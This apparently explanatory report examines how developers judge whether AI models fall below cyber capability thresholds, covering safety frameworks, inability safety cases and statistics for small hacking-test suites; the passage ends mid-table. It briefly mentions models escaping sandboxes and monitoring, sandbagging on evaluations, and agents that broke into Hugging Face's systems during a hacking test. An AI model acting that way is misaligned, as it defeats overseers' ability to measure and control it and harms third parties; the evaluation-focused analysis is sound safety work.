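# How far a model sits below a cyber capability threshold, judged from noisy test scores

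## Cyber capability thresholds and what it means to be below one

A cyber capability threshold is a written description of the hacking an AI model could do, or help a person do, that would commit its developer to stronger safeguards. Several companies that build the most capable models publish such thresholds, usually alongside others for biological weapons and automated AI research. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developers intend to test models in a way that does not underestimate their abilities, and they commit to halting development if a dangerous ability emerges before the safeguards are in place.

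Before releasing a new model, a developer has to decide which side of the threshold it is on, and much of the evidence is scores on hacking tests. The estimated distance between the model's ability and the threshold is its margin. A developer who calls a model "below" the threshold is claiming that this margin is greater than zero.

Hacking is on these lists mainly because software lets attacks scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which ties the company's practices to Californian and European law, cites the risk that a model lets less skilled people mount large, sophisticated attacks, or makes such attacks do more damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the company's thresholds, adds a reason specific to AI companies. A model that hacps well and can act alone for long stretches might get past its developer's sandboxes and monitoring, and the developer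 would then lose track of every other risk too. The document defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI tracks an ability this closely only if it meets five criteria. One is that people have, or can build, tests whose results closely follow the potential for harm. The whole scheme depends on this criterion, which is also the hardest of the five to check because nobody can run the real attack to see whether the test predicted it.

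### What the thresholds describe

High is one of OpenAI's two cyber thresholds. A model reaches it if the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating operations from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A hardened target is one whose owners have taken care to leave few openings. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses it.

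Critical also has two conditions, and meeting either is enough. The first is that the model can use tools, without human help, to find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists.) The second is that the model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a high-level goal.

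Before OpenAI releases a model at High, it must have safeguards against misuse that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It must also have security controls around the model during development. Large-scale internal use also requires protections against the model doing harm of its own accord. At Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. Its own rule is to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

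These texts are from April 2025. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). It had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, it was still planning that update, although it already suspected that its model Astra had reached Critical.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, the model meets the higher threshold, Critical, and the company released it broadly with strengthened protections. A stronger successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section of evaluations for the Critical cyber assessment.

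The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a "critical capability level" for cyber at the point where a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's threshold is instead based on the tasks a model can automate. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation but set no formal threshold for it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic revise these documents often, so these versions may not reflect their positions at the end of 2026.

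OpenAI's wording contains no numbers, so measuring a margin requires judgment about how many systems count as "many" and what counts as "reasonably hardened". Because either condition suffices, one convincing demonstration under one of them puts a model at Critical, but the developer has to show that the model meets neither condition to place it below.

### What the tests measure

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI, in a warning about its coming models, noted that GPT-5 had scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. There is no established way to convert 76% into a number of hardened real-world systems, and the two scores alone don't show whether the later model was just short of the High threshold, far short of it or past it.

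A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a self-contained hacking puzzle that the player solves by finding a hidden string, called the flag. In a simple one, a web page's login form might put whatever the visitor types straight into a database query. The player types a fragment of query language instead of a name, gets into the administrator's account and finds the flag there. Evaluators like the format because they can grade it automatically by checking whether the model found the flag.

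A task suite is a fixed set of such challenges with one combined score. For example, a model that solves 30 of the 40 challenges in a suite on spotting vulnerable code scores 75%.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a multi-step attack. One example is Zero Energy, described in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute, a research body within the UK government, built an imitation company network, had its security design reviewed, and deliberately planted no route in, so a model has to find its own path and then follow it. This task is much closer to what the thresholds describe than a login puzzle is, but it is still only one simulated network.

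Every score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget that evaluators use to draw out what a model can do. A model that has to write an exploit in a single reply, without running any code, may score much higher when given a command line, a debugger and several hours, because it can then test the exploit and fix what fails. OpenAI says it tests at the highest-capability settings, with the best available supporting software, on a version of the model that almost never refuses.

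### The inability argument

Getting from a model's score on puzzles to a claim about its danger to power stations and banks takes an argument. The most explicit attempt at one is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long written them. The template covers the inability argument, which holds that the model is not capable of causing serious harm even with every safeguard removed. The alternatives are to argue that safeguards would stop a capable model, or that a capable model would reliably behave well. Inability is the simplest of the three arguments, and developers largely relied on it at the time, often without spelling it out.

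The argument starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim is too broad to test, so the argument breaks it into threat scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. The argument depends most on the next step, which Goemans and colleagues call substitution. They replace a claim about the world with a claim about a test that should stand in for it. The table works through one scenario. The scenario and the task suites come from Goemans and colleagues, and the percentages are invented.

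| Link | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | With the model's help, a technical non-expert attacks critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice | No easier route to serious harm is missing from the list |
| Proxy task | One suite of CTF challenges on finding vulnerabilities, another on exploiting them | A model that fails the challenges would also fail at the real work |
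| Score | The model solves 25% of the discovery suite | The evaluators drew out its full ability |
| Margin | Apprentices without AI solve 40%, so the model is 15 percentage points short | The people who set the baseline resemble real attackers |
| Verdict | Below the threshold | The exploitation suite and every other test set-up agree |

The template includes no margin, only binary claims that the model did or did not beat the apprentice baseline. Goemans and colleagues consider this a shortcoming and suggest attaching probabilities to the claims and carrying them up through the structure. Without probabilities or something similar, a model one point below the baseline gets the same verdict as one thirty points below it.

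The template also lists ways the argument can fail, which it calls defeaters. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model is bad at. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, leaving gaps in the list of scenarios that its writers don't know about. Adding up scores on separate skills can miss what a model achieves by combining them. The chain also applies only to conventional attacks. Nobody can write a proxy task in advance for a new kind of attack, so the template relies on monitoring for such attacks after release and updating the safety case. This makes it harder to apply to OpenAI's Critical threshold, because one of the threshold's two conditions is about novel strategies.

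In their template, Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test the easiest harmful scenarios first, because a model that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage anything worse. This was a sensible way to limit testing in 2024, but the easy scenarios cannot support an inability argument once a developer treats its models as High. The developer then has to argue that its model cannot carry out attacks on hardened systems, for which realistic tests are scarce and expensive.

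Developers still make inability arguments. In the system card for the GPT-5.6 family, the safety document published with the release, OpenAI rated the models High but below Critical because GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but, in testing, could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. This argument omits the intermediate steps. Full safety cases remain some way off. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI describes them as an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

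### Below, at, and "cannot rule out"

At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Every model the framework covers first takes a set of automated tests. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score fixed beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. After reading the results, the group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as attacks led by human experts or tests by outside evaluators. The scores alone don't determine the finding, because the group also considers things like the quality of the tests. It then sends its recommendation to the company's leadership, who make the decision.

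If the automated scores stay under their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is below the capability threshold and recommend nothing further. The framework therefore allows this conclusion from automated scores alone, although it needs more support than the conclusion that a model has reached the threshold.

OpenAI publicly reported three different verdicts in 2026. It judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below Critical. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it placed Astra at the threshold, after experts had watched the model turn unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system into working attacks (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

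A verdict of "cannot rule out" means that the results so far fit a model on either side of the threshold. Unlike "below" and "at", it describes the evidence rather than the model, so it doesn't imply that the model is nearly at the threshold. A model well short of the threshold can also get this verdict if the only tests available are ones that every recent model passes. It does more harm to make the reverse mistake and treat a lack of proof that a model is at the threshold as proof that it is below. The inability argument requires a developer to show that the model is below.

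A developer can also act on a threshold before deciding whether a model has reached it. In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach its High threshold.

### The cost of being wrong

If a developer judges a model to be below a threshold it has in fact reached, the model is released without the safeguards that the developer's own policy requires. Any resulting harm would be of the severe kind the threshold is meant to prevent, and it may be impossible to undo. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively recall an open model, because users can copy and redistribute it. At the Critical threshold, the danger begins before release, inside the company's own network.

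The opposite mistake wastes time and money and damages goodwill, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much. After the verdict of 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The company had also stopped some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model's development specifically over cyber concerns. The verdict was not the only reason for the disruption, because OpenAI was also responding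 to an incident in which its agents, while taking a hacking test, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

False alarms also hurt people outside the company. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at launch, including work by network defenders, who have the most to gain from a model that finds flaws.

Still, a catastrophe may be irreversible, unlike a delay, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the claim that a model is below the threshold and to treat "cannot rule out" much like "at" until better evidence arrives. OpenAI did roughly this in August. But if a developer's tests are so poor that every model comes out as "cannot rule out", the threshold no longer distinguishes between models, and each expensive pause will add to the pressure to approve them without good evidence.

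### Two kinds of error

Scores go wrong in two ways, and only one of them yields to more testing.

Random error in a test score comes from chance, both in the model's attempts and in the choice of challenges. A model that solves a challenge about half the time will pass on some attempts and fail on others. A suite of 40 challenges may also happen to include several that suit the model, and another suite drawn the same way would give a somewhat higher or lower score. More attempts reduce the error from individual attempts, and more challenges reduce the error from which ones were drawn, so with enough of both the score becomes stable.

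Systematic error pushes the score in the same direction every time, so repeating the test doesn't remove it. The news site Thesis9 reports in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that, on Zero Energy, the model broke into the simulated network in all 12 attempts. That result is unlikely to be luck. But the simulation had no security team to notice the intruder, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. More attempts under the same conditions would not have corrected for either problem.

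Both of those flaws make the model look more capable than it is. A developer hoping to show that a model is below a threshold has more reason to worry about errors that make it look weaker, mainly poor elicitation. Goemans and colleagues divide poor elicitation into two kinds. Evaluators may not try hard enough, for example by using weak prompts or leaving out tools, or the model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 they thought it very unlikely that the models of that time could sandbag. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists sandbagging as a research area and, where elicitation cannot overcome it, prescribes assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored.

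The problem remains even with honest models and diligent evaluators, because elicitation techniques keep improving after the test. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model may do in use. In the invented example above, the model scored 15 points below the apprentices. If next year's tools would add 20 points to its score, a test suite ten times as large would have measured the 15-point gap more precisely but still led evaluators to the wrong verdict. Evaluators can reduce this risk by gathering evidence with different weaknesses, such as expert attacks on real software or tests by an outside team with its own tools, and by leaving a safety margin below the threshold. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting thresholds conservatively for this reason, and some developers add an alert threshold, a test score set low enough to give warning before a model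 reaches the capability threshold.

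## How much a score from a few dozen tasks can show

The most realistic hacking tests tend to have few tasks, so chance strongly affects their scores. The table gives the sizes of some suites that evaluators used in 2026. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a survey of the public evidence on one family of Anthropic models, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

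| Suite | What the model has to do | Tasks | Effect of one task on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Recover flags in challenges from four CTF competitions | 40 | 2.5 points |
| CVE-Bench | Exploit known flaws in web applications | 40 (OpenAI runs 34) | 2.5 points (2.9 for OpenAI) |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software resembling OpenAI's internal systems | 22 | 4.5 points |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | Carry out a whole attack on an emulated network | 15 | 6.7 points |
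| Elite challenges, from the testing company Irregular | Attack real software or hardware at the Elite level of difficulty | 7 | 14.3 points |

Some test suites are larger. The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI runs has 869 challenges, but each one gives the model a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Tests that leave more of the work to the model usually cost more to build and have fewer tasks.

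### The interval around a single score

Suppose a model would solve a share p of some large pool of tasks. Evaluators draw n tasks at random and let the model try each once. The score will typically miss p by about one standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n). Evaluators don't know p, so they use the observed score in the formula. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points for 40 tasks, 10.7 for 22 and 12.9 for 15. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

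The textbook 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. For a model that solves 8 of 12 tasks, the standard error is 13.6 percentage points and the interval runs from 40% to 93%.

This method computes the standard error only at the observed score, although the spread of scores depends on the true rate. The Wilson interval corrects for that. It includes every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error computed at that true rate. If the model solves s of n tasks and z = 1.96, the interval is

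(s + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(s(n − s)/n + z²/4)

For a score of 8 out of 12, the interval is centred on 9.92/15.84, or 62.6%, with a half-width of 23.6 points, so it runs from about 39% to 86%. The centre is below the raw score of 66.7% because the formula pulls results towards 50%, more strongly when there are few tasks.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower end, 35%, is the true rate at which a model would solve 8 or more of the 12 tasks only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end, 90%, is the rate at which a model would solve 8 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. This method guarantees that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate, but the intervals are usually wider than that guarantee requires.

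| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 40 | 12% to 38% | 14% to 40% | 13% to 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 40% to 93% | 39% to 86% | 35% to 90% |
| 1 of 22 | −4% to 13% | 1% to 22% | 0% to 23% |
| 0 of 7 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 35% | 0% to 41% |

The top row matches the invented model that solved 25% of a suite while apprentices solved 40%, assuming the suite has 40 challenges. The model's Wilson interval just reaches the apprentices' score, so a 15-point gap is barely enough to show that the model is below them. The apprentices' score also has error, which makes the gap even less certain.

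### Whether the textbook interval is good enough

The two papers that evaluators are most likely to consult about error bars disagree. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended the textbook confidence interval. Miller, who works at Anthropic, was mainly objecting to the publication of scores without error bars. The paper treats the central limit theorem as safe for any test with many questions, and its examples have between 164 and 9,622 questions.

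Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reject the method for suites of fewer than a few hundred tasks. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with known true success rates, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. The method fails most visibly at the extremes, as the last two rows of the table show. A model that solves 1 of 22 tasks gets an interval that includes negative success rates, and a model that solves none of 7 gets an interval of zero width, which implies no uncertainty about its true rate.

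Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating every true success rate as equally likely. For 8 of 12 tasks, the Bayesian interval is also about 39% to 86%. The Bayesian method can also give probabilities directly. If a model solves 10 of 40 tasks, it gives a probability of about 3% that the model's true rate is above 40%. Goemans and colleagues wanted such probabilities in safety cases.

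Miller recommends that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the textbook method for tests with thousands, so the two papers disagree less than the second one's title suggests. For hacking suites of 10 to 40 tasks, Bowyer and colleagues have the better case, since the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute as the textbook one. For a model that solves 10 of 40 tasks, switching to the Wilson interval moves the ends by only about two percentage points. The choice matters much more for scores near zero, which a developer would most like to cite as proof that a model lacks the ability.

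### When a model solves nothing

A model whose true success rate is p fails all of n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that zero successes cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound is one-sided, meaning that the whole 5% risk of error is on the upper side, which suits a question about how capable the model might be. (The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval puts only 2.5% there, so for seven tasks it reaches 41%.)

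If a model solves none of the tasks, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 35% for seven tasks, 21% for 13, 13% for 22 and 7% for 40. For more than about 20 tasks, 3 divided by the number of tasks is a good approximation. A developer who wants to show that the true rate is below 5% needs 59 tasks with no successes.

OpenAI reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of Irregular's seven Elite challenges. A model that could solve a third of all such challenges would still fail seven in a row about 6% of the time. The result is weak evidence that either model is incapable of such work, and it doesn't distinguish the two models, whose results differ widely elsewhere.

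Failed attempts at a single task support a much narrower claim. Epoch AI notes that, in tests by the AI Security Institute, an April version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a cyber range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model completed it in none. Zero of 10 puts an upper bound of 26% on a model's chance of completing Cooling Tower in one attempt, but gives no bound for other networks. Three successes against none also isn't a clear difference between two models, because equally able models would produce a split that lopsided about one time in five.

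### Variance between tasks and between attempts

Most evaluators let a model try each task several times. Counting every attempt as a separate observation usually makes the standard error look much smaller than it is. For example, ten attempts at each of 20 tasks would count as 200 observations, giving a standard error of 3.5 points at a score of 50%.

Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of tasks and a part that comes from the attempts. With n tasks and K attempts at each, the variance of the score is

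(variance between tasks + average variance between attempts / K) / n

More attempts per task reduce only the variance between attempts. Miller's example assumes that the model's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks, from 0 to 100%. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the average variance between attempts is 1/6. For 20 tasks with 10 attempts each, the formula gives a variance of 0.005 and a standard error of 7.1 points. A single attempt at each of 200 tasks would have a standard error of 3.5 points, so the 200 attempts at 20 tasks give the same precision as 50 independent ones. Even unlimited attempts at the 20 tasks would lower the error to just 6.5 points.

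In the extreme case, a model either always solves a given task or always fails it. Repeat attempts then add no information, so 10 attempts at each of 20 tasks provide only as much information as one attempt at each.

Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to remove the variance between attempts. In one of the paper's examples, the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and lowering the temperature makes it get each question either always right or always wrong. This eliminates the variance between attempts but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

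Whether the error bar should include the variance between tasks depends on what the score is for. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that someone who cares only about one particular set of questions needs to count only the variance between attempts. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. For OpenAI's own engineers, Sandbox Bench is partly a measure of benchmark accuracy, because they want to know which kinds of software around their models need hardening. The capability thresholds describe what a model could do to systems in general, so judging a model against them requires generalized accuracy and the wider error bar.

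### Resampling whole tasks

The bootstrap estimates this wider error without a formula. Evaluators draw a new set of results at random, with replacement, from the ones they have, recompute the score, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recomputed scores is the interval. When each task has several attempts, evaluators have to draw whole tasks with all their attempts. Drawing single attempts would treat them as independent and repeat the mistake of counting 200 observations where there are 50.

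In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran each model three times on the 39 challenges in their version of Cybench. They then resampled the challenges, keeping the three runs of each challenge together.

| Model | Cybench score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 87.2% to 99.2% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.3% | 76.9% to 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 61.5% to 86.3% |
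| DeepSeek v4 Pro (smaller budget) | 43.9% | 29.8% to 57.9% |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.8 is 25 points wide. If the 117 runs had been independent, the textbook interval would have been about 66% to 82%, or 16 points wide. The difference in width implies that the runs gave about as much information as 48 independent ones, so the second and third runs of each challenge added little.

The bootstrap is also unreliable for small suites, because it can only reuse results that evaluators already have. If a model solves every task, every resampled score is 100% and the interval has no width. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals were too narrow for small suites, much like the textbook ones. As a rough check, evaluators can put the average score and the number of tasks into the Wilson formula, ignoring the extra attempts. For Claude Opus 4.8 this gives 59% to 85%, close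 to the bootstrap result. The Wilson interval is, if anything, too wide, because averaging several attempts at a task can only reduce the variance of that task's score.

### Tasks from the same source

Results on different tasks can also depend on each other. If several challenges attack the same program, a model will tend to do well on all of them or fail them all, depending on whether it understands the program. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 when tasks from one source are no more alike than any others and 1 when they always give the same result. With m tasks from each source, the variance of the score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the tasks were independent. This factor is called the design effect. The same formula applies to repeated attempts, with each task as a source and m as the number of attempts at it. In the example of 20 tasks,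 ρ is 1/3 and m is 10, so the design effect is 4 and 200 attempts give the same precision as 50 independent ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary on a maths test built by generating many variants of each problem from a template. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from only 10 templates. The ordinary confidence interval was about equally wide in both cases, but the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

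Qiu also found a much smaller effect in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Which project a task came from explained only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results. Still, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 drawn at random from the whole set.

Nobody seems to have published such figures for hacking tests, but the tasks in some of these tests are clearly clustered. SRE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to test reverse engineering, has 262 programs, all derived from 19 originals. If ρ were 0.5, the 262 tasks would give as much information as about 35 independent ones. All 41 flaws in another suite, ExploitBench, are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Its score cannot show how a model would do against other software, however many V8 flaws the makers add.

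Resampling can account for shared sources if evaluators draw whole sources instead of individual tasks, but only if there are enough sources. In Qiu's maths data, 95% intervals from this method contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On the programming tasks, the figure was 53% with two projects and 0% with one, because differences between projects can't be estimated from a single project. To correct for this, Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on other tasks, or from other systems' results on the same tasks, and widens the ordinary interval to match.

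Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical testing pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, so the true standard errors are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as those reported.

### Two models on the same tasks

Developers often argue that a new model is above or below a threshold by comparing it with an older one whose abilities they know better. OpenAI reports, for example, that Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench and Sol on one. The Wilson intervals, 27% to 65% for Astra and 1% to 22% for Sol, don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

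The difference between two models can be statistically significant even when their intervals overlap. In the Cybench results above, the intervals for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash overlap by almost eight points. But when Kassianik and colleagues resampled the difference between the two models challenge by challenge, GPT-5.5 came out 7.7 points ahead, with an interval of 1.7 to 15.4 points that excludes zero. Comparing models task by task is more precise because both face the same tasks, so much of the variance between tasks cancels when evaluators subtract one result from the other.

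With one result per task, evaluators can compare two models using an exact paired test, usually called McNemar's test. It counts only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed. If the models were equally able, each would be equally likely to be the one that solved such a task. OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra also solved the one target that Sol did. If it did, Astra alone solved nine targets and Sol alone solved none. The chance of a split at least that lopsided between equal models is 2 × (1/2)^9, or about 0.4%. If Astra missed that target, the split is ten to one and the chance is about 1.2%. Astra is clearly the better model on these targets in either case.

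The size of the gap is much less certain. Under the first assumption, the paired difference is 41 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 62 points by Miller's formula. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give 18 to 64. Pairing narrows the interval only slightly because Sol solved so few targets that the two sets of results have little shared variation to cancel out. Both intervals also assume that the 22 targets are independent. Outsiders can't check whether several targets share code, because OpenAI is withholding the names of the software until its makers can fix the flaws.

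Results for parts of the suite show even less. Astra solved four of the five runtimes (programs that execute other code), five of the 14 file parsers and one of the three proxies that control outgoing traffic. The Wilson interval is 38% to 96% for runtimes and 6% to 79% for proxies, so these results don't establish that Astra is better at runtimes than at proxies.

The paired test needs at least six tasks on which the models differ, all favouring the same one, before the chance that equal models would produce such a split drops below 5%. Some suites cannot realistically provide that many. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of ten long attacks, Astra solved nine at least once and Sol solved six. Even if Astra solved everything Sol did, three tasks favour Astra and none favours Sol, a split that equal models would produce a quarter of the time. Success rates over repeated attempts are more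 informative there, and Astra averaged 59%, 32 points above Sol.

Miller gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a paired comparison would detect 80% of the time:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n)

Here ω² is the variance between tasks in the gap between the two models' chances of success. Each σ² is one model's average variance between attempts, and each K is the number of attempts it gets per task. If both models' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and have a correlation of 0.5, then ω² is 1/12. (Miller's worked example uses 1/9, apparently an arithmetic error, and so gives 969 instead of about 727 as the number of questions needed to detect a three-point gap.) With 40 tasks, the smallest detectable difference is then about 29 points with one attempt per task and 15 points with ten.

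Extra attempts therefore help more in comparisons than with single scores. Wang found that in real results from many model pairs, mostly on coding and maths tests, attempts usually added more noise than tasks did once the comparison was paired. On a test of 164 coding problems, pairing and averaging over attempts together cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. For more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) fits one statistical model to all the results at once, and Miller's paired and clustered formulas are special cases of it.

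### Tasks that nobody drew at random

Each of these intervals describes how far a score would move if evaluators drew a new set of tasks from the same pool. Miller asks readers to imagine that the questions came at random from an infinite, unseen population. Tasks in hacking tests are not drawn at random. Cybench uses tasks chosen to be recent and meaningful and to cover a wide range of difficulty. OpenAI picked targets for Sandbox Bench that resemble its own internal software.

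Choosing tasks by hand can raise or lower a score. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. On a suite that is half easy and half hard, it scores 50%. If only a fifth of the real systems an attacker might face are easy, the model would succeed against 26% of all those systems. A larger suite with the same mix would not correct the error. Qiu found a small effect of this kind in the programming tasks. Giving every project an equal chance of selection, regardless of how many tasks it had, lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points.

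Choosing tasks deliberately can also make the usual intervals too wide. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and difficulty levels in a maths test the same from draw to draw, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. An evaluator who always builds suites with the same mix of tasks will get scores that vary less than the binomial formula predicts. But that mix may still be a poor guide to real targets, however consistent the scores are.

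Kassianik and colleagues call their Cybench intervals descriptive checks and decline to draw formal conclusions from them about any wider population of tasks. Most intervals on hacking scores can sensibly be read the same way. They give a reasonable idea of how much chance alone could have moved the result, and a reader should usually allow for at least that much.

Official guidance from 2026 helps more with calculations than with judging whether test tasks resemble the attacks a threshold describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), uses statistical models to estimate the difficulty of each task and the sources of variance. With the difficulty estimates, an evaluator can at least see how far a score depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*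 sought comments until 31 March 2026 on a separate draft about running automated tests of language models and agents. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of agents that use tools over many steps, which include most serious hacking tests, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them too. Developers therefore still have to justify their choice of tasks themselves.

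## One attempt or many: pass@1 and pass@k

A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. An evaluator could accurately report that result as a 20% success rate or as a solved task.

The two usual measures are pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt solves a task, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does, averaged over tasks. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k on that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 10% chance per attempt, pass@k is 41% for five attempts and 72% for twelve.

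### Estimating pass@k

One way to measure pass@k is to run k attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any of them works, but the result is noisy because each task contributes only a 0 or a 1. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, reduced this noise by running more than k attempts at each task and calculating how often a random selection of k of them would include a success.

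Say a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts out of n, where C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!). A selection without any success has to come entirely from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) of those. The estimate is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over tasks. If there are fewer than k failures, every selection contains a success and the estimate is 1.

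The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. All k attempts in any given selection fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is the share of selections in which every attempt failed, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k. Subtracting this from 1 gives the true pass@k.

There are 1,820 ways to choose k = 12 of 16 attempts. If one attempt succeeded, 455 of those selections leave it out, so the pass@12 estimate is 1 − 455/1,820, or 0.75, which matches the 12 in 16 chance that the success is among the twelve chosen. If two attempts succeeded, only 91 selections leave out both, and the estimate rises to 0.95.

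Chen and colleagues show that substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k, instead of doing the counting, gives a biased estimate of pass@k.

| Successes in 16 attempts | pass@1 | pass@12, unbiased | pass@12, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6% | 75% | 54% |
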